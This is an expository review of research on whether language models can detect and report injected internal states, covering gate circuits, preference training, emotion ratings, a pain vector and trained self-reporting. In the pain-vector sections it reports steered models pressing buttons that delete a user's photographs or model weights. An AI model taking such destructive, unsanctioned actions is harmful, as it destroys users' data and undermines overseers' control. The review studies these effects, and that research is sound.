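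| Remainder from the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Both parts mattered, and by similar amounts.

In the second test, the researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected A − B in some trials and B − A in others. These vectors are opposites, so at most one of them could trigger detection if it required a push one way along a single direction. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones.

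These results rule out a single linear "yes" direction, but not a bias that arises in a more complicated way. The direction d also seems to affect the model's manner. One end promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other promotes "confused" and "ambiguous". Steering with d on ordinary prompts made the replies more assertive and enthusiastic. The model may therefore report some concepts more often partly because they make it answer more confidently.

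### Evidence carriers and gates

The researchers looked for the components involved by replacing the output of each later attention layer or MLP with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45, 73% of the way through the model, had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly increased reports of an injection when copied from an injected run into an ordinary one.

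About three-fifths of the detections survived the loss of the MLP in layer 45, so Macar and colleagues are only partly right to describe MLPs at about this depth as causally necessary and sufficient for detection. Other layers may carry the rest of the signal or compensate for the damage through self-repair.

The researchers then used transcoders to look inside the MLPs. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP's output using many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. They scored each feature by how much it directly favoured "yes" over "no":

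score = (direction the feature writes · direction from "no" to "yes") × (feature's activity)

The 200 features with the most negative scores became candidate gates. The top-ranked one, in layer 45, activates in ordinary text on words just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". In the experiment, it was most active without an injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger, whichever sign the vector had.

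Other features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, do the opposite. They become more active as the injection grows stronger, and their output inhibits the gates. Most are in the layers just after the injection, whereas the gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers relate to the injected concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to several concepts and are normally active around interjections and informal transitions. The proposed chain is:

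injected concept → carriers become more active → gates become less active → the model stops answering "no"

An example with invented numbers shows how this could explain the detection of opposite vectors. Let s be the strength along some direction. One carrier computes max(0, s), another max(0, −s), and the gate's activity is 10 minus twice their sum. The gate's activity is 10 at s = 0. The first carrier reduces it to 4 at s = 3, and the second does the same at s = −3. The gate therefore responds to both directions even though each carrier responds to only one.

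### What the interventions on the circuit show

Macar and colleagues changed the gates and carriers in both directions. Their "ablation" restores a feature to its value in a run without an injection, which for a gate means turning it back up.

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Gates restored in injected runs | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Gates in ordinary runs set to their injected values | 0% | at most 25.1% |
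| 441,000 carriers restored in injected runs | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| The same carriers in ordinary runs set to their injected values | 0% | about 10.5% |

The researchers chose the gates because the gates directly favour "no", so turning them back up was almost bound to produce more "no" answers. The finding that an injection turns the gates down is more informative. Restoring the 200 features that most favour "yes" had no measurable effect on detection, so an injection seems to work more by weakening support for "no" than by adding support for "yes".

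The carriers are harder to interpret. The 441,000 features make up about 7% of all transcoder features in the layers after the injection, a much larger group than the circuit for the name-mover task. The researchers also required the carriers to write in a direction that inhibits the top gates. Restoring all the carriers roughly doubled the strongest gate's activity, while restoring features with only a weak connection to it did little. This supports the proposed link, but changing so many features could disturb the model in other ways, so a random set of 441,000 features would be a good control for the drop in detection.

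A separate calculation also pointed to layer 45. The researchers multiplied each feature's sensitivity to the injection strength by the answer's sensitivity to that feature:

contribution = (change in feature per unit of strength) × (change in answer per unit of feature)

These contributions, summed over all the features at one layer and the part that the features fail to capture, equal the total effect of a small change in strength. The gate with the strongest direct effect also stood out here, although the method had not selected it in advance.

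Naming the concept also depends on these parts, but less than detection does. When the researchers began the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. This fell to 46.2% with the gates restored and to 38.3% with the carriers restored. The model named concepts best after injections in late layers, while detection was best after injections in the middle layers. This difference is the study's main evidence that naming and detection use largely separate mechanisms, and it agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald found in Qwen.

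### The role of preference training

The base version of Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one (about 40%). To find out which stage of post-training changes this, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from several stages. Neither the base model nor the version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, could distinguish the two kinds of trial. The version after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), could distinguish them. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

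Let p be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the start of this training, and q the increase for the rejected one. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β(p − q)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The loss falls as the gap between p and q widens, so the model learns from the difference between the answers. The constant β controls how strongly this gap affects training.

The researchers then trained their own supervised versions in several ways, using the same 5,000 pairs each time. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate. A negative value means the model reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one.

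| Further training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another method that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with randomly shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The improvement came from the contrast between good and bad answers rather than from exposure to good ones alone. The subject of the answers hardly mattered. Pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8 points and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9. It is strange that preferences between answers to mathematics problems help a model detect changes to its activations, and the researchers did not find out how.

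A reader commenting on the researchers' summary of the study suggests that preference training may only allow information the model already has to influence its answer. This fits the finding that the top gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base version of Gemma. But the researchers measured the base model with transcoders trained on the assistant version, and their features may fit the base model less well, which could explain part of the difference.

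DPO also can't explain most of Gemma's ability. The official assistant version scored +38.2 points, but when the researchers trained the base model with DPO, it scored +4.6 at best, and −4.9 with the β that worked best for OLMo. Something else in Google's post-training must also contribute.

Some of what models learn in post-training seems to suppress reports of injections. Removing a direction tied to refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Training on pairs of answers in which the preferred one affirmed having internal states also increased detection in most of the five models tested, and false positives stayed near zero. Training on pairs that favoured only an emotional tone increased false positives sharply, so a change in tone alone does not explain the improvement.

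### A vector trained to bring out reports

Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the output of one MLP on every run. They trained it to make the model name the concept when there was an injection and deny an injection otherwise. With the vector in layer 29, the detection rate for 100 concepts left out of training rose by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points, and there were still no false positives.

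The researchers conclude that the model had an ability it rarely used. The vector contains a general "yes" direction, and a model that just said "yes" more often would be expected to produce false positives too. But adding a fixed amount to the "yes" logit can avoid false positives if injected runs are already closer to "yes" than ordinary ones. Suppose the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is −2 with an injection and −9 without. Adding 5 makes these 3 and −4, so the model says "yes" only when there is an injection. The result is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of run already differed inside the model, but it does not show that the model represented this difference as a fact about itself.

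The vector also made other self-reports worse. In a test similar to Lindsey's prefill experiment, the model recognised text that someone else had written for it 36.3% of the time without the vector and 16.1% with it. On two sets of exam questions with planted hints, the model reported less often that a hint had changed its answer. The rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set and from 44.6% to 19.4% on the other. The vector also made the model's replies about half as long. The researchers attribute these side effects to the short, assertive answers in the training data.

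### Gate heads and router heads

The second study, by Zou and colleagues, avoids yes-or-no questions. It uses the ten-position task from the previous section, in which the models found the altered token in 44% to 66% of trials on average. Without an injection, the models did poorly with some labels. With shuffled number words, for example, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 27% of 30 prompts, and Gemma on 50%.

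The researchers added a vector three to six times as long as the original activation in one of the first four layers. If a vector six times as long is at right angles to the activation, the result has a cosine of 1/√(1 + 6²), or about 0.16, with the original. Little of the token's own content is left, so the findings may not extend to the subtler injections in other studies.

The researchers first looked for attention heads that affect whether the model reports any position. They trained a search procedure to select 32 heads in the middle layers (3–4% of all heads) and swapped their outputs between runs at the last token of the prompt.

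| Answer and condition | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" after an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| "None" after an injection, selected heads restored to normal | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| A position without an injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| A position without an injection, selected heads set to injected values | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

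Zou and colleagues call these gate heads. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects. The researchers searched separately for heads that suppress reports when restored and heads that produce reports when altered. The two sets share only 16 to 18 heads, so "the gate heads" are two overlapping groups.

To find the heads that select the position, the researchers restored one head at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy barely changed for most heads, but it fell for one head in Llama and two in each of the other models. These router heads are in a later layer and attend to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers forced them to attend to a different candidate, Qwen named the new position in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. Gemma still named the original position in 28% of trials, so other parts of that model must also carry information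 about the location.

### The crossed patching experiment

The researchers then took two runs with injections at different positions and copied the gate heads' outputs from the first and the router heads' outputs from the second into a third run with no injection. If the first run's injection is at position 3 and the second's is at position 7, an answer of "3" means that the gate heads determine the location, and an answer of "7" means that the router heads do.

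Qwen and Llama named the router heads' position in 38% of trials but the gate heads' position in only 3%. For Gemma, the figures were 40% and 5%. Most of the remaining answers from Qwen and Gemma were "none", but Llama named one of the other eight positions in about a third of trials.

In another test, the researchers restored the gate heads to normal during a run with an injection, but gave the router heads their outputs from an injected run. The models still answered "none" in 76%, 54% and 74% of trials, so they often failed to report the location even though information about it was available.

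This crossed pattern is much better evidence for two roles than either set of ablations alone, but the roles are not completely separate. In Gemma, altering the gate heads while holding the router heads at their normal values made the model report a position in 43% of runs without an injection. Altering both groups raised this to 62%. The search method also encouraged the separation. While searching for heads that produce reports, the researchers fixed the router heads' attention on the correct position, which made the search less likely to select heads that carry the location.

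The gate heads may also explain why models locate some concepts better than others. Zou and colleagues found that the main change in these heads' keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for well-located concepts as for the others, but it matched the heads' queries 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The heads thus seem to respond more to the direction of a change than to its size. When the researchers removed the five largest components of each gate head's response to changes in the values, accuracy on the well-located concepts fell from 84% to 14% in Gemma and from 48% to 5% in Qwen. In Llama it fell only from 69% to 57%, so these heads explain much less of that model's ability.

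### How the two accounts fit together

Macar and colleagues found the mechanism in MLPs, with no single attention head or layer mattering much, whereas Zou and colleagues found it in attention heads. Much of this apparent conflict probably comes from the tasks. In Macar and colleagues' task, the concept vector is already present at the position where the model answers, so an MLP there can respond to it directly. In Zou and colleagues' ten-position task, the altered token comes earlier in the prompt, and only attention can carry information from it to the answer. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs' role, so the two mechanisms could be parts of a longer chain.

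The word "gate" also means different things in the two studies. In the first, a gate feature is active by default and promotes the answer "no", while in the second, the gate heads carry a signal that leads the model to name a position. In both, restoring the gates to their normal values produces a denial. Researchers could test whether the two kinds of gate are connected by running the ten-position task on the larger Gemma model. If restoring its gate heads also reactivated the "no" features in layer 45, the two studies would have found different stages of the same mechanism.

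Zou and colleagues criticise the earlier study for relying on transcoders, which only approximate the model's computation, and on another language model to grade the replies. The first objection casts more doubt on the descriptions of the features than on whether the features matter, because the interventions changed the output of the real MLP. The ten-position task has the better measure of success because it needs no grader.

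Some doubts about ablation apply to both studies. A head or layer can look unimportant when removed alone because others compensate, so the search for router heads may have missed some with backups. Both studies used replacement values from ordinary runs on the same prompt, which is better than using zero. But the injection already puts the model in an unusual state, and restoring 32 heads on top of it creates a mixture that the model never produces by itself.

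### Whether a gate represents the model's own state

These circuits are hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that every injection adds the same push towards "yes", but injections could still push the model away from "no" in general. The gate features in Gemma respond to negative answers in all kinds of text. If an injection suppresses them whatever the question, it would also make the model less confident in answering "no" to unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. Hahami and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller Llama model, where injections shifted answers to factual questions as much as answers about injections. Measuring the gate features during unrelated questions would show whether this also happens in Gemma. The ten-position task is less affected, because being less likely to answer "none" does not help the model pick the right position.

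Even a circuit specific to injections might respond to a disturbance without representing it as the model's own. Singh and colleagues compare the ability to represent it that way to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. In their view, a state that merely varies with another state does not describe it. They call the work on carriers and gates "first steps" towards the evidence they want.

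Zou and colleagues take the gate heads' ability to block a report as indirect evidence for Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. But many ordinary tasks may also include a step that can block an answer. For example, a model asked to give the position of an animal name in a list, or answer "none", must locate the word and determine whether it names an animal. Blocking the second step would suppress the answer even if the word's location were still available, but that step would not represent the model's own state.

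The features' ordinary functions also favour a modest interpretation. The gates are linked to "no" and the carriers to geology or interjections, which fits Lindsey's suggestion that the reports rely on mechanisms with other purposes. A mechanism that developed for something else could still monitor the model's state, but it should then respond differently to an injection than to strange text.

Researchers could check this by recording the gates' activity while the model reads Singh and colleagues' prompt about being obsessed with olives. If the gates became as inactive as they do after an injection of "olives", they would be responding to something both conditions share, such as oddness or the concept itself. If they stayed active, their inactivity after an injection would at least depend on something specific to the injection.

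## Reports of emotion and pain, and models trained to report

Researchers inject concepts such as "bread" because the answers are easy to check. Reports of distress or pain would matter much more, and developers already ask models for similar reports. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's welfare assessments have models rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale.

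### Asking a model to rate its feelings

Martorell and Bianchi tested such ratings in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. The researchers built probes for four contrasts: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning. To build each probe, they told the model to answer in each of the two opposing states and took the difference between its mean activations. The probe score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

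After each reply, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before the conversation continued. They averaged over all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

A model that gives "7" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40% has a rating of 7.4.

Over the ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. Within a turn, even among cases with a significant positive relationship, the probe score on the preceding reply explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the rating. Bad probes are unlikely to explain this mismatch, because steering along the probe directions changed the tone of every model's replies as expected.

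The probes explained more of the rating, 13.6%, when the researchers read them at the start of the answer to the rating question. But by then the question had changed the activations, moving the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved the score just as far, so the shift is not specific to questions about feelings. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that a probe at this position may pick up the number the model is about to write.

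Steering shows that the ratings depend on these directions. Changing the steering strength from negative to positive moved the ratings by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state, and in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But in the two small Llama models also tested with 20 random vectors as a control, only four of the eight effects were larger than those of every random vector.

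The ratings also barely distinguished one state from another. A rating was most closely associated with its own probe in 9 of the 32 combinations, where chance would give about 8, although a comparison with shuffled probes found a slightly stronger association with the right probe. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the happiness rating's association was 0.10 with the happiness probe and 0.77 with the interest probe. Larger models did no better. A researcher who only steered these models would have seen the ratings move with the state and might have called that introspection.

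### An injected pain state

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, reported a direction that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and painless bodily sensations. When they added it to fine-tuned models, the models chose to press buttons described as deleting a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 50% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, asked whether models can report this state.

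Ferrara used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion. He tested the Qwen models with and without an adapter, a small set of added weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop a model from denying that it has feelings. Ferrara added the pain vector while each model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he asked the model to report whether anything had changed and to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

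Each control tests a different reason why a model might answer "pain" without reporting its own state.

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| No vector | The model would choose "pain" anyway |
| Random vectors that change the next-token probabilities by the same amount | The model notices any disturbance of that size |
| The same transcript, with the steered answer but no vector | The model infers its state from what it wrote |
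| The steered model judges the tone of a neutral passage by someone else | The vector makes the model find the emotion in anything |
| An unsteered model reads the steered answer | Any reader could recognise the emotion in the text |

The models almost never named the pain. In the three smaller configurations, the rate was zero in 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In the other combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 when it had only the transcript. The larger Qwen model never named it in 2,880 trials.

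In those runs, the vector was not active on the question or the report, so Ferrara repeated the test with it active throughout. At about the dose used in *The Pain Axis*, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At two and a half times that dose, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports, but under the same vector it also attributed pain to neutral passages 38.3% of the time.

Only the smaller Qwen model with the adapter named pain more often for itself than for the passage, by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.9). This is weak evidence of a report, because it is one of ten such comparisons for pain. The high dose is also a poor test, because the models often wrote lines such as "I'm a fake, I'm a fraud" instead of choosing an option, and another model had to label the text. This difference was more common for sadness and fear, which the models named more often for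 themselves than for the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 points.

The information was present at the last token before the report, where a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the transcript alone. Ferrara also trained adapters on 80 tasks to report the injected state, and they were correct on all 40 new tasks in the four configurations tested. The text was the same in every condition, so these reports must have depended on the activations.

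The pain vector also changed what the models did. In one test, the larger Qwen model, without its adapter, could press a button that deletes the user's photographs or one that turns on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials with the pain vector, 29.2% with a sadness vector, 22.5% with a random vector and none without a vector. The order of the buttons may account for part of this difference. In another version, where the alternative button did nothing, the model with the pain vector deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials with the buttons in one order but only 15.8% with the order reversed.

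### What the missing reports can show

A small effect could still produce no reports in 120 trials. Suppose that in a share p of trials, the injected state lets a model give a correct answer it could not have given from the transcript alone. The chance of seeing no such trial is (1 − p)^120, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 2.5%. For most combinations, Ferrara can therefore rule out a rate above about 2.5%, but only for the models, questions and doses tested.

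It is less clear that "pain" was the right answer. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:", none of 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. With a fairly strong pain vector, all ten completions contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". The model's state may have been closer to worthlessness, which was not among the options. Ferrara also let the smaller models describe themselves freely and found no excess of correct reports, but the judge sorted those descriptions into categories that did not include guilt or shame.

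Other vectors do produce negative self-reports, including the one in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, which was taken from punished behaviour in a maze. These reports also need to be compared with judgements about something else, since that comparison explained away Llama's reports of pain. A model's denial is also poor evidence for a welfare assessment, because a model that answers "nothing changed" may still carry a state that affects its choices.

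### Positive controls and d′

A null result means little if the experiment could not have detected a report. Researchers check this with a positive control, a case where they know the effect is present. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara used a model trained to report interventions as the positive control.

The study measures success with d′ ("d prime"), which comes from research on perception:

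d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of altered trials on which the model reports a change, and F is the share of unaltered trials on which it does. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with H = 84% and F = 16% therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that reports a change equally often on both kinds of trial has a d′ of zero.

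Ferrara trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400 random directions and tested it on 100 others. The model reported all 100 alterations and gave no false alarms in 100 unaltered trials. These perfect scores would make d′ infinite, so a common correction counts the hit rate as 99.5% and the false-alarm rate as 0.5%, which gives a d′ of 5.15. That is the highest value possible with so few trials, so it reflects the size of the test as well as the model's ability.

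The two untrained models that Ferrara tested most had a combined d′ of 0.004 over 11,216 pairs of trials. Someone using their reports to pick the altered trial from each pair would be right 50.07% of the time. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a given margin, put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. These results exclude unreadable answers, and when Ferrara counted those answers as not reporting a change, d′ became −0.12.

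The results from the trained model show that the procedure can detect reports of this kind of intervention, but not that the untrained models could make such reports. The null result does not contradict the finding that larger models detected injected concepts, because these alterations had no concept for a model to name, and earlier studies found random vectors much harder to detect than concept vectors.

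### Whether training reveals an ability or installs a detector

Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa developed the training that Ferrara adapted. The first version of their work, *Training Introspective Behavior* (November 2025), used one model with 7 billion parameters. The revised version, *Steering Awareness*, covers seven models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The training used 500 concepts, injected about two-thirds of the way through the models' layers. The training examples also included random vectors, runs without a vector, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 did worst, detecting 43.3% of injections and naming 29.1% of the concepts. None of the trained models reported an injection on runs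 without one.

A model that names new concepts cannot simply have memorised which vector goes with which word. Rivera and Africa argue that training redirects an existing computation. They fitted a formula, Av + b, that predicts how an injected vector v changes the activation at the last layer. In Gemma 2, the formula worked almost as well before this training as after it, with cosines between predicted and actual changes of 0.79 and 0.83. But this shows only that the vector has a predictable effect on the last layer, which might be true whether or not the model could ever report it.

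The transfer tests suggest that training installed a new detector. Rivera and Africa also built vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length. The trained Gemma model detected at least 64% of injections when these vectors had a cosine of about 0.7 or higher with the training vectors, but at most 9% when the cosine was below 0.3. A general sense that something was wrong should not depend so heavily on how the researchers made the vector.

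Training on only a few states transfers even less to new ones. Ferrara trained the smaller Qwen model to report six directions, including pain and fear, then injected five new directions. With the wording used in training, the model named the new directions correctly in at most 6% of trials. It reported sadness as pain every time and anger as fear in 70% of trials, each time using the label of the most similar training vector. Training on hundreds of concepts probably forces a model to learn a more general rule, which would also explain why Hahami and colleagues' Introspection Fine-Tuning worked on concepts left out of training.

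Singh and colleagues suggested checking whether a model's other processes use the information that something is abnormal. The trained models did not use it to resist steering. Vectors that pushed Gemma towards a wrong answer succeeded 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% after. General damage from the training may explain part of this increase, because Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

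Training a model to report its states may create a new ability or make an existing one easier to use, and the effect may differ between models and between states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 already detected over a third of injections, and adding a single trained vector greatly increased that rate. The vector is one fixed list of numbers with little room for a new detector, so training it probably made an existing ability easier to use. Kulveit and colleagues also found that a Qwen model's last layers suppressed a "yes" present earlier in the model.

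There is no comparable sign for pain. When Ferrara applied the logit lens at Llama's last layer, the pain vector lowered the log-probability of the answer "pain" by 0.01, while the vectors for joy and the ocean raised their own answers by 1.06 and 2.22. In Qwen, the pain vector raised "pain" by 0.86, but a random vector raised "something unusual" by 1.58. It is therefore more likely that the adapter that reports pain perfectly created the link between state and word than that it uncovered an existing one.

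### Self-reports and outside decoders

A probe that reads pain from activations is an outside decoder, a tool whose output the model never receives. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) contrasts such decoders with self-attributed reports, in which a model describes its own state. Geiping objects that models trained to detect steering learn about events that never occur in normal use.

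Geiping instead trained models to report ordinary internal facts, such as which expert the router ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". Such reports are like proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, in that an observer can check them. Training changes the weights, and so changes the routing. If the correct answers came from an old copy of the model, the model being trained could learn to give them only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run that the training step used.

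The models learned to answer most types of question, and even those with 256 experts per layer learned to report their routing with some accuracy. They did not learn to report what share of the routing weight the leading expert received.

A harder test used rounding errors. When two experts are almost tied, these errors can change which one is selected, depending on whether the same text is processed alone or in a batch. The trained model named one of the two but did no better than chance at identifying the selected one. A model that predicts its routing from the text would fail in the same way, because the text is identical and only the internal state differs. However, the models beat chance on most artificial changes to the routing, which suggests that their reports depend at least partly on the internal state.

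### Which states a model can put into words

A state can affect behaviour without reaching a report if only some of a model's representations are available for speech. Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that traced Claude's naming of injected concepts to a small part of each vector. They find that part with the Jacobian lens, which works like the logit lens but first multiplies the activation h by a matrix:

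J = average of ∂(final activation)/∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The derivative, averaged over many prompts, measures how much a small change in h would change the final activation at the same or a later position. The lens can therefore show words the model is not about to say.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They repeated the swap across 14 categories, splitting each concept vector into a part made of word directions and the rest, with both scaled to the same size. Swapping the word directions put the new word among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. The 59% partly reflects the method, because the lens selects directions that affect words. The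 5% is more informative, because the rest makes up most of the vector.

The question a model is asked can determine whether information becomes reportable. Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, Claude gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when they asked for the part of speech. Something similar may help explain why the ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study matched the probes better after the question.

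A report can be wrong about information the model is using correctly. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude said the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish. The pain vector might likewise affect choices mainly through its unreportable part. This is only a possible explanation, because Ferrara used different models and did not divide the vector into reportable and unreportable parts.

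The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote that part of the commentary, distinguish the availability of information for speech and reasoning from a system's monitoring of itself. They see clear evidence of the first in Claude but only preliminary signs of the second. They note that even for simple addition, a model's account of how it got the answer has little to do with the method it used.
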